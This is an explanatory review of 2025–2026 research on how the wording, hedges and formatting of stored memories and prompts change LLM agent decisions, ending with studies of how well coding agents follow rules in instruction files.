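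Kimi K2.6's behavior is harder to justify. The model may treat "is working" as a sign that the information is fresh, but that is a guess. Its reversal came mostly from projects and affiliate posts. For workplaces, its results went in the same direction as GLM-5.2's, by 8 pairs to 3. The study doesn't show that the models' caution was correct, because it counted how often they acted without asking, not how often the action was wrong. It also didn't test how people read the two forms.

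Even a reader that interprets the verb perfectly has a further problem, because the verb in the note may be the writer's. Suppose users choose the two forms equally often, and the writer flattens 68% of progressive statements, as DeepSeek V4 Flash did. The share of simple-present notes that began as progressive statements is then

0.68 / (1 + 0.68) ≈ 40%.

With mem0 and Gemini 3 Flash, which flattened 12%, the share is about 10%. For workplaces, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Luna flattened every progressive statement, so a note like "The user works at Corvida" gives no information about which form the user chose. A progressive note is much better evidence of the user's wording, because writers almost never introduced the progressive themselves.

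In 40 of the 47 cases where Graphiti flattened a statement, its note was identical, character for character, to the one it wrote from the simple-present version, so a person reading the store also could not tell which wording the note came from. Even someone who knew the original wording would need to know which model will read the note to predict its effect, since swapping GLM-5.2 for Kimi K2.6 can reverse it.

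### Lost hedges

The word "probably" is a more explicit cue than aspect. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested what happens when a note states an uncertain claim as a fact. An agent had to grant, deny or escalate requests for access to company resources. Its memory contained the false claim that Alice was an administrator, when she had permission only to view files. Kwon put different wordings of the claim directly into the prompt. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted. An agent that fully accepted the claim would wrongly grant 81%.

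| Wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "reportedly an admin" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| "probably an admin" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The word "probably" in a stored note stopped both Claude models from granting requests they shouldn't, but "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. When the note used "reportedly", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in 18 of 19 explanations that the clearance was unverified, but it still granted the request. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned this.

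Attributing the claim to a source generally made little difference. "A user states" left the rate at or near the maximum for every model except Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell to 47%. Kwon concludes that the agents respond to how confidently the claim is phrased, not to its source.

The zeros in the table come from runs in which the models always chose the most probable token. In a related test with ordinary sampling, Sonnet wrongly granted 27% of requests when the note contained "probably", compared with the 67% expected if it had fully accepted the note. The word's effect also depended on the task. Kwon repeated the experiment with an agent that approved expenses against an inflated budget, where full acceptance meant 38% wrong approvals. Putting "probably around" before the sum reduced wrong approvals to 5% for Haiku but only to 33% for Sonnet, although "probably" had stopped Sonnet from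 granting access.

The five models were not the newest available. Kwon also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the access task, and it wrongly granted access an average of 5% of the time across three hearsay wordings, compared with 54% for GPT-4o-mini. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini still did so 41% of the time. Stronger models may make this error less often, provided that the text they receive still contains the hedge.

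Kwon reports that mem0 and LangMem, another memory tool, turned casual remarks into confident facts every time. But the five remarks contained no hedging words, so whether the tools remove doubt is less clear than the paper's title suggests. For example, mem0 stored "Alice made admin last Friday" as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." The note sounds more official, but the user had expressed no doubt.

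A smaller test of Zep, a hosted service that stores facts in a graph, is better evidence. In notes about 12 invented people, Zep never recorded "probably an admin" as fact, but it recorded "rumor has it" claims as fact in 11 cases and claims attributed to someone in all 12. Panthi and colleagues found similar losses with expressions of time. In their test, mem0 with DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes.

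### Questions that mean the same

A model that responds to "probably" in a stored note is using information. Some other changes in wording convey almost no information, and a model that responds strongly to them is much harder to predict.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave models a false statement followed by a prompt for the same fact, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model could follow the context and answer London, or answer Warsaw from its training. The "memory" in the paper's title is this trained knowledge, not a set of notes. The researchers kept the false statement and varied the ending among five versions:

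- "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"
- "The capital of Poland is"
- "Poland's capital is"
- "I learned that the capital of Poland is"
- "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

In Pythia, a family of older research models, changing the ending could shift reliance on the context by 80 percentage points or more. Across the 31 models checked, the largest gap between endings ranged from about 7 points in the GPT-2 family to 95 in Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B never gave the trained answer after the question-and-answer ending, but gave it 71% of the time after "The capital of Poland is" and 95% after "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

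"Of course" suggests common knowledge, so a shift towards Warsaw is somewhat reasonable. The 71-point gap between a question and a plain unfinished sentence is much harder to justify, because both call for the same fact. "Poland's capital is" had equally odd effects on the Pythia models. It pushed them towards the answer learned in training when it came straight after the false statement, and towards the false answer when 128 tokens about plant cells came in between.

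The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to working agents. Fouilhé and colleagues used raw text without the chat markers that the newer models expect, and they didn't let reasoning models reason. A false capital also contradicts a fact the model saw many times in training, while a user's $400 limit for flights doesn't. A note that an airline has moved to another terminal might contradict what the model learned, and the phrasing of the user's question could then affect which terminal the assistant gives.

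### Preferences stated directly or in passing

The user's wording can also affect whether an agent stores a preference in a usable form. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) wrote each of 1,000 preferences and personal facts into a conversation in three ways. A user with a pollen allergy, for example, might state it outright, mention frequent sneezing in an email that needs polishing, or describe itchy eyes at a spring festival and ask for tablets that won't cause drowsiness.

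Two tests followed. One asked directly about the fact ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). The other set a task in which the fact should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. A language model judged whether the answer took the allergy into account better than an answer from the same model without memory. These are the percentages for two models that had the full conversations in their context:

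| | Stated outright | Mentioned in passing | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: recalled it | 99.0 | 37.2 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o: acted on it | 37.7 | 22.7 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash: recalled it | 99.5 | 56.1 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash: acted on it | 71.9 | 37.6 | 50.8 |

The model had the most trouble recalling facts mentioned in passing, even more than facts it had to infer, probably because the conversation was about something else. GPT-4o could describe almost every directly stated preference but acted on fewer than two in five. Someone who tested the assistant only by asking about its notes would therefore greatly overestimate how reliably it acts on them.

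GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, acted on 16.3% of the preferences it could recall when it had the full conversations, and on 54.6% when it used mem0's short notes. Feng and colleagues then examined 722 cases in which the model using mem0 had recalled a preference without acting on it. They gave the model the original piece of conversation and, if that failed, a plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy." The conversation fixed 31% of the cases and the plain statement another 53%. In the remaining 16%, the model still ignored the preference.

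The researchers chose these cases because they had failed, so a few might have passed on any second attempt. Still, the plain statement often worked where the user's own conversation hadn't. Rewriting can make a fact buried in a conversation usable, though it can also lose a cue.

### Keeping the user's own words

Panthi and colleagues propose storing both versions. The travel assistant's spending limit might then look like this invented record, which has the four fields they tested:

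```
said: "We're keeping flights under $400 each for now."
fact: Flights must cost no more than $400 per person.
form: present progressive
observed: 3 March
```

If the assistant has only the second line, it has a firm rule. The first line suggests that the limit might have changed by August, so it could be worth interrupting the user to ask about the $430 nonstop.

Other work supports keeping the source. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) found that extracted facts were easier to retrieve than the original dialogue but lost 14.5% more of the information needed for the reference answers. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) gives an example of a summary that turned "use type hints everywhere" into a preference for "a consistent code style with type hints", losing "everywhere". *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) argues for keeping records of past episodes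 separate from the lessons a model draws from them.

In an exploratory test, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote notes on the 120 facts from the action test, once as free text and once as records. The free text dropped the progressive from 99 of the 120 progressive statements. Every record quoted the user's sentence, but the "fact" line usually dropped the progressive too. The table shows how often two readers then acted without asking. Each cell gives the count for simple-present statements, then for progressive ones, out of 278 to 291 pairs.

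| What the reader saw | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text note | 160, 156 | 129, 128 |
| Full record | 177, 82 | 180, 138 |
| Record without the user's words | 157, 133 | 161, 153 |
| User's sentence alone | 137, 77 | 94, 53 |

The record restored the distinction that free text had erased, mostly because of the quoted words. With the record, GLM-5.2's decisions on progressive facts were also close to those it made from the user's own sentence. They matched 218 times, compared with 176 for free text and 221 when GLM-5.2 saw the user's sentence twice.

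For Gemini 3 Flash, however, decisions based on records matched decisions based on the user's sentence no more often than those based on free text did. Records also made the model less cautious. It acted without asking on 138 progressive facts when it saw the record, compared with 128 when it saw free text and 53 when it saw the sentence alone. Labelled fields may make a note look more authoritative, which would be an effect of format rather than wording.

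Telling the writer to preserve the cue is a simpler remedy, but it also works unevenly. An instruction to preserve tense and aspect eliminated flattening for Luna and Qwen3-8B, but barely helped GLM-5.2 and raised OLMo-2-32B's flattening rate from 59% to 100%. Kwon had more success with hedges, cutting wrong grants from 45% to 10% with a prompt that told the writer never to upgrade a tentative claim. The agent still acted on claims that users had stated confidently. Kwon recommends putting the doubt into the claim itself, because several models ignored an "unverified" label next to a confident statement.

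A quotation also needs its date. LangMem stored one of Kwon's remarks as "Alice was promoted to admin last week", which becomes misleading a week later. Even when a note keeps the exact words, a model may not read it carefully. When Kwon stored each remark verbatim, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped granting the improper requests, but the other four models granted as many as before.

Sometimes the missing context is in the assistant's words. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then tested whether a model would adopt it in a later answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one in 5.7% of cases when it had the whole conversation, and in 41.2% when it had mem0's notes instead. The notes kept the user's belief but dropped the context that corrected it. With mem0,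 the rate barely changed when the assistant argued against the belief during the conversation, but it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. A record that quoted only the user would have the same gap. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by having the memory system store the assistant's side of the conversation too.

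## Layout, markup and other formatting of memory text

An agent's software can lay out the same memory entry as a bullet, a sentence, a JSON object or a set of labelled fields. In 2023, researchers found that even an extra space or a change in capitalization could shift a model's test score by many points. Later work traced much of this kind of sensitivity to how researchers had scored the answers. In newer tests, formatting changes affect average scores much less, but they still change individual answers. Storing memories as labelled fields instead of prose has improved an agent's answers, partly because the agent retrieved more of the right memories.

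### Generating equivalent formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied prompts that show a model one or five worked examples and then a new case to solve. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules for building formats out of parts. The basic part is a field, which has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules join fields with, for example, a line break or a double bar, and number list items as (A), [A], I. or 1.

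Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and labels. They can differ only in separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering. The grammar also excludes combinations that people are unlikely to write, such as line breaks inside fields that share a line.

The researchers' program, FormatSpread, samples equivalent formats and estimates the spread between the model's best and worst accuracy. Testing hundreds of formats on every case would take a lot of computation, so the program tests them on small batches of cases. It gives more batches to the formats that look most likely to be the best, then does the same for the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers in total, its estimate was within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the answers were divided equally among the formats.

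Across 53 tasks, with ten formats each, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The paper's headline figure is 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta. A wider search over 320 formats found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 for GPT-3.5, and a median of 17 and a maximum of 88 for LLaMA-2-70B. Trying more formats can widen the spread but not narrow it, so spreads are comparable only between searches of similar size.

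In one task, the two formats below differed only in the space after each double colon. The braces stand for the text of a case.

```
41.8% correct        61.6% correct

input:: {}           input::{}
output:: {}          output::{}
```

In another task, changing the labels "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. But all capitals did better in a third task, where "PASSAGE" and "ANSWER" scored 44.1%, compared with 37.2% for "Passage" and "Answer".

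Accuracy also didn't change smoothly as the format changed step by step. For each of 24 tasks, Sclar and colleagues tested 300 sequences of three formats, with one small alteration at each step. If accuracy changed smoothly, it should usually have risen twice or fallen twice. Chance would produce this 33.3% of the time, because two of the six possible orders of three different scores run steadily up or down. It happened in 32.4% of sequences for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. A developer therefore can't count on reaching a good format through a series of small improvements.

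Sampling error may have hidden some smooth trends. Each score came from 250 cases, so its standard error was about 3 points. About three-quarters of single alterations changed accuracy by less than 5 points under the same scoring method.

A format's performance on one model was also a poor predictor of its performance on another. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the same holds for memory, a template tuned for one reader model may be no better than any other after an upgrade.

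### How scoring can create a difference

Sclar and colleagues scored answers in two ways. In probability ranking, a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. In prefix matching, the model writes freely and a program checks whether its text begins with the right answer.

Which format scored higher could depend on the scoring method, so a researcher who used only one method could reach a conclusion that the other would contradict. One task asked whether a passage contained a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Removing the colon after each label raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% under probability ranking but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% under prefix matching.

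Suppose a test asks the invented travel assistant for the flight limit in its notes and offers two answers, A for $250 and B for $400. With one template, the model's first token is "B" 90% of the time. With another, the probabilities for the first token are 97% for "The", 2% for "A" and 1% for "B", and the model writes "The limit is $400 per person." Probability ranking compares only "A" and "B", so it records the wrong answer, A. Prefix matching also marks the response wrong, because it doesn't begin with "B". The model used its memory correctly with both templates, but both scoring methods report a large effect of format.

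Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that errors like these account for much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored most answers twice, once with the benchmark's usual automatic method and once with a language model that judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% across templates with the automatic method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its average was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point.

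They also compared the models' rankings under the different templates. In the table, a correlation of 1 means all the templates produced the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. The last column comes from a separate check in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, automatic scoring | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
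|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

On MATH, the rankings were as stable with the automatic scorer as with the judge. This scorer simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so it accepts a correct answer in an unexpected form. Automatic scoring is therefore not a problem as long as it doesn't reject correct answers for their form.

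The 12 templates differed in layout, instruction wording and answer labels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of format from that of the other changes.

### Steady averages and changing answers

The last column of the table fits the paper's title less well. Across all six benchmarks, people judged the answers the same way under every template for 73% of questions. For the other 27%, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. The models always chose the most probable token, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. Gains and losses can cancel out in the average, as they can with the order in which software processes records.

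The 27% figure overstates the risk of changing the template once, because each question had 12 chances to produce an odd result. The human verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, of 0.81. For right-or-wrong verdicts, this implies that two randomly chosen templates would differ on at most (1 − 0.81) × 0.5, or about 9%, of the questions. A difference of that size matters little in a benchmark average over thousands of questions, but it can matter to a user whose assistant is booking a single flight.

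Some later work still reports that models are dangerously sensitive to phrasing. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, changed the terms and sentence structure of medical questions, but not their layout, and concluded that minor changes in phrasing can lead to harmful advice. The study tested five fairly old models on 100 questions per condition. GPT-3.5's share of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% when the terms were changed, and to 94.2% when the sentence structure was changed.

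These scores don't settle the dispute. The main results measure how closely responses resembled a reference text, how often they were valid and how often they followed instructions, but not how often the diagnosis was right. Similarity can fall when a model phrases a correct answer differently, which is the error Hua and colleagues describe, and it can stay high when a response leaves out a "not", as Alkaeed acknowledges. Some substitutions also changed the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

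In one response from the study, the model changed its diagnosis from chronic lung disease to fluid on the lungs after a change in sentence structure, which is an error under any scoring method. In another, the diagnosis stayed correct, but the model ignored an instruction to use "answer" and "explanation" as the keys of its JSON output. A sensible judge would accept that answer, but software that looks for a key called "answer" would find nothing.

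An agent's own software often requires input in an exact form. If the travel assistant's search tool needs a number for the highest price, and a change in the memory's formatting leads the model to write "under $400" instead of 400, the search may fail. The agent's developer has to treat that difference as a fault, even though a benchmark should count both answers as correct.

### Retrieved documents as JSON, HTML, YAML and Markdown

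The experiments so far changed the instructions or the layout of the whole prompt. In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025), Yang, Wu and colleagues changed only the retrieved text, which is closer to what happens when software renders a memory. They paired questions with Wikipedia documents and gave a model each document as plain text and in four other formats. A program marked a response correct if it contained the right answer anywhere.

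The table shows results for Mistral-7B on about 11,000 pairs in which the document contained the answer and the model could also answer without the document. All figures are percentages.

| Format | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | – | – | 70.8 |
| JSON | 8.0 | 3.5 | 66.4 |
| HTML | 9.3 | 3.7 | 65.2 |
| YAML | 4.8 | 4.4 | 70.4 |
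| Markdown | 4.0 | 3.5 | 70.4 |

The first two columns are shares of all pairs. JSON and HTML lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points. YAML hardly changed accuracy, but about 9% of the verdicts differed from those for plain text. Questions that Mistral-7B couldn't answer from its training resemble questions about a user's private details. On these questions, accuracy fell from 53.3% with plain text to 50.5% with JSON and 49.2% with HTML, and stayed above 52% with the other two formats.

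These figures include sampling noise. In the same experiment, adding an irrelevant date to the documents changed only about 5% of the verdicts, so noise alone should account for no more than that. JSON and HTML changed 11% to 13%, and rewriting the documents in simpler language changed 15%, more than any of the formats.

Strict scoring doesn't explain the effect either. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on documents from a web search and had a language model judge the answers. Changing the format left the verdict unchanged in 93.8% of cases for Mistral-7B, compared with 94.0% under the original scoring. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was unchanged in 90.8% of cases under both scoring methods.

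They also tested larger models on a harder set, made up of cases in which both small models had switched between right and wrong. These are the shares of verdicts that stayed the same, averaged over the four formats:

| Model | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, writing notes on the documents first | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.0% |

The larger models were steady on most cases that the small ones had failed, and they would probably be steadier on ordinary documents. Reasoning first made the verdicts less steady, although it usually helped in the tests of position. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, had a rate 7 points lower than DeepSeek-V3's. Some of that gap may be noise, since two long chains of reasoning can diverge even from the same prompt.

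Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by training Llama-3.1-8B to give the same correct answer whichever version of a document it received. On the web documents, which differed from the training material, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the format changed rose from 90.8% to about 96%.

### Personal memories as prose or as fields

Mei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *According to Me*, compared two formats for stored memories. Their benchmark draws on about four years of real emails, photos and videos, and has 1,038 questions, such as what a trip's hotels cost in total. A small model turned each item into either a one-sentence prose description of the event or a set of labelled fields for the time, the place, the people or things involved, and any text visible in a photo.

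In one test, the researchers gave the answering model, Qwen3-VL-8B, exactly the memories it needed, so retrieval did not affect the scores, which are out of 100.

| Questions | Prose | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and amounts (360) | 81.8 | 85.0 |
| Lists (139) | 69.3 | 90.4 |
| Open-ended (514) | 61.9 | 69.5 |
| All of the above | 70.0 | 77.8 |
| Separate hard set (25) | 25.6 | 47.3 |

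The overall gain of nearly 8 points is hard to attribute to chance. The 22-point gain on the hard set is much less certain because it amounts to five or six questions.

Scoring may again account for part of the difference. The biggest gain on the main set was on lists, which a program scored by how many items matched the reference list. A model can copy names and labels from fields, while a model working from prose might give the right items in other words. But the open-ended answers, which a language model judged, also improved, by 7.6 points.

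Mei and colleagues say that the two forms contain the same information, but in their own example the prose version places an ice hockey match in the "afternoon", while the time field gives 15:00. A question about the exact time would be easier to answer from the fields because they are more precise, regardless of layout. The comparison therefore probably combines an effect of format with a small effect of content.

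When the system had to find the memories first, fields also helped it find them. For each of three retrieval systems, the table shows the share of needed memories that appeared in the first ten results, followed by the final score.

| System | Needed memories found, prose | Needed memories found, fields | Score, prose | Score, fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 66.4% | 69.6% | 42.9 | 47.7 |
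| Self-RAG | 61.8% | 68.7% | 42.1 | 50.3 |
| ATM-RAG | 61.8% | 68.7% | 42.0 | 51.0 |

These systems select memories by their text, so the format of a stored entry can determine whether it reaches the model. Formatting added later, at the rendering step, can't affect selection. Developers can also use different formats for search and display, for instance by searching over fields and then giving the model a sentence.

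The comparison covers only one answering model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers also gave other models the needed memories, apparently only as fields. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86.0 and GPT-5 scored 85.3, so replacing Qwen3-VL-8B with either one helped about as much as replacing prose with fields. The researchers did not test whether these stronger models would also do worse with prose.

### Treating the model as a function

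In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), Liu and Chu offer a mathematical account of why prompts with the same meaning can produce different outputs. They start from the hidden state at some layer of a language model, which is the list of numbers that represents the prompt at that layer. They treat the remaining layers as a function that takes this hidden state and returns the probability of the next token.

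Call the hidden states of two equivalent prompts h₀ and h₁, and let π(y | h) be the probability of a particular next token y given the hidden state h. The effect of switching prompts is the difference

Δ = log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀).

If a switch raises the probability of a token from 40% to 60%, Δ is log 1.5, or about 0.41. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the function near h₀ by a straight line, or by its equivalent in many dimensions:

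Δ ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀).

Here g is the gradient, a vector that gives the rate at which the log probability changes as each number in h₀ increases. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The full expansion has further terms, which the approximation drops because they become negligible when h₁ is close enough to h₀. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then sets a limit on the approximate effect:

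|Δ| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If the model is insensitive to small changes in its hidden state, or if it represents the two prompts almost identically, the output can barely change.

Liu and Chu measured both lengths in open-weight models with up to 4 billion weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero to about 70, so the limit rose overall. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier in which pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together over most layers. They argue that language models are sensitive to format because equivalent prompts don't move closer together in this way.

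The contrast is weaker than it looks. For the image classifier, the researchers scaled every vector to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They can't have done this for Llama, given a distance of 70, so some of the growth may come from longer vectors in later layers.

A high limit also doesn't mean that the output changes much. Suppose g is (0.3, 0) and the hidden states differ by (0, 70). The limit is 0.3 × 70 = 21, which allows the probability to change by a factor of more than a billion. But the approximate effect is 0.3 × 0 + 0 × 70 = 0, because the hidden state moved in a direction that doesn't affect the token's probability. The straight-line approximation is also least reliable when the two states are far apart, which is where the account relies on it most.

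Some evidence suggests that the distance matters in practice. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit tended to score as more sensitive on an existing measure. Forcing the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer also reduced the sensitivity, but that is close to guaranteed because the later layers then start from the same vector.

In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by extra or missing spaces, changed capitals and stray punctuation. Replacing one to three words with synonyms moved it least. Liu and Chu suggest that typing errors break words into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. A change that a human reader would barely notice can therefore alter the model's input more than replacing a word with a synonym.

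In most of the models, the choice among 12 templates also explained more of the variation in the next token's logit, its score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, than the choice of question did. The choice of template can explain most of this variation without changing any answer if each template raises or lowers the logits of all the possible answers equally, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

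## Memory files and message slots in working agents

In 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, moving a rule from the top of an instruction file to the bottom made no detectable difference to how often the agent followed it. Compliance varied much more between coding tasks, and it tended to fall as the agent wrote more code. The type of message the software puts a memory in, such as the system message or a tool result, can matter more than the memory's place in a file, but the direction of the effect depends on the model and the task.

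### One rule at five places in a file

Developers write Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file themselves, but it works much like a memory entry because the agent reads it at the start of every session.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, put one easily checked rule in the agent's configuration file. The rule required every new or changed function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, the agent never wrote this comment in 1,669 functions, so any such comment it wrote with the file was a response to the rule.

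To test position, McMillan placed the rule at five points in a 250-line file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did five coding tasks ten times each for every position. These are the percentages of functions with the comment:

| Line of the rule | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67.7% |
| 63 | 63.2% |
| 128 | 64.0% |
| 187 | 64.0% |
| 250 | 61.8% |

If position had no effect, differences this large would still be common (p = 0.83). The results also show no U-shape, since the middle of the file did about as well as the bottom. The largest gap, 5.9 points between the top and the bottom, is close to significant on its own (p = 0.055), but not after correcting for the ten possible pairs of positions (p = 0.55).

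The study failed to find an effect, which is weaker than finding evidence that none exists. McMillan's margin of error doesn't support his conclusion that the design rules out effects above about 6 points. The observed gap was 5.9 points with a margin of 5.9 points, so the interval runs from zero to almost 12. His simulations are a better guide, and they gave the study a 99% chance of detecting a 10-point shift in compliance. An effect that large is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

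McMillan has direct evidence that two other features of the file, its size and the presence of a conflicting instruction, have little or no effect. For each, he calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factor for file size was 0.096, so the data were about ten times more probable if size had no effect than if it had the kind of effect he specified in advance. The factor for a conflicting instruction was 0.053, or about 19 to 1 in favour of no effect. He reports no such evidence that position has no effect.

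Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. The Bayes factor for file size tests for a steady rise or fall, so it is less informative about a rise followed by a fall.

For the conflict test, McMillan used a second instruction file, AGENTS.md, to tell the agent to keep such comments out of function bodies. Compliance was 64.1% with this contradiction and 63.7% without it, a difference of only 0.4 percentage points.

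The position test also covers only a small range of the positions a rule can have in an agent's context. A 250-line file is about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens long. If a session grows to 60,000 tokens, lines 2 and 250 are both near the start of the context, at most 5% of its length apart. The test therefore can't show what would happen if the agent read the same rule halfway through its work.

### Compliance over a session

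McMillan found a clearer pattern in the order in which the agent wrote its functions. The odds that it included the comment fell by about 5.6% on average with each further function (odds ratio 0.944, 95% interval 0.937 to 0.951). Odds are the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying, so an agent that starts at 80% compliance has odds of 4 to 1. At the average rate, ten more functions would reduce those odds to about 2.2 to 1, or 69% compliance.

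The actual decline wasn't steady, and it varied by task. The table covers the three tasks in which the agent wrote many functions. An odds ratio of 1 means no overall trend.

| Task | Functions per session | Compliance | Odds ratio per further function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% | 1.005 |
| Refactor a sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% | 0.955 |
| Build an analytics page | 15.0 | 71.3% | 0.831 |

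In the login task, compliance fell early and then recovered, with no overall trend. The 26.2-point gap between the sidebar and analytics page tasks is larger than any difference McMillan found between file layouts. The sidebar was the only task that mainly involved editing existing code, but the two tasks also differed in other ways, so this one comparison can't show that agents follow rules less often when editing.

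McMillan hadn't planned to test for the decline and noticed it while analysing the data. Patterns found this way can arise by chance, although chance is a poor explanation for one this strong. The decline also appeared with Claude Opus 4.6 and in a second, larger codebase. He still thinks the finding needs independent replication.

### Whether distance explains the decline

Each new function is further from the rule than the last, so a model that favours recent text might gradually neglect it.

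Several details fit this explanation poorly. In the 756 sessions with at least one omission, the median first omission came early, at the fourth function. The agent still included the comment in 55% of later functions, so it hadn't lost access to the rule. Compliance also varied with the kind of code. In the analytics task, it fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth in component files, which hold reusable parts of a page. It stayed high throughout in files that define whole pages and layouts, even though they were just as far from the rule.

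The position test is also a rough check. Moving the rule from line 2 to line 250 brought it about 2,500 tokens closer to every function. If each function adds 500 tokens to the context, the move would offset the distance added by about five functions, and at the average rate of decline, compliance should have risen from 67.7% to about 74%. Instead, it was 61.8%. But if each function adds several thousand tokens, the expected gain would be too small for this test to detect.

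The study can't separate the effect of distance from the effects of other things that change during a session. The agent writes different kinds of functions later, and its unmarked functions accumulate in the context, where it may imitate them. To isolate distance, a researcher could add unrelated text before some functions while keeping the order and type of code the same.

Repeating the rule near the work might help whichever explanation is right. In 112 of the 1,150 main sessions, the agent explicitly acknowledged the rule, and 72.0% of the functions it acknowledged had the comment, compared with 62.8% of the others. This fits the idea that a model uses a note more reliably after restating it, but the agent may have mentioned the rule when it was already more likely to comply.

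### How far the result extends

The test used one simple rule, one prompt per session and a human-written file. It didn't include notes the agent wrote for itself, or long conversations in which software summarises earlier text. Compliance also varied between models given the same file. Opus 4.6 followed the rule in 54.9% of functions, 12.8 percentage points below Sonnet 4.6.

McMillan also kept the rule's wording fixed, and wording can have a larger effect than the one he found for position. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), Claude Code with the newer Claude Opus 5 followed direct instructions 78.0% of the time and conditional ones 64.2% of the time. Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference. Qwen3-Coder-Next complied less than 1.5% of the time however the instruction was worded, so rewording the rule would hardly have helped.

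One extra sentence can make coding agents much more likely to follow a project's existing code when an outdated instruction file contradicts it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested a sentence written for this purpose. Claude Code's choices matched the code 7.5% of the time without the sentence and 94.4% with it. For OpenAI's Codex CLI, the figures were 0.8% and 88.3%. Without the sentence, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

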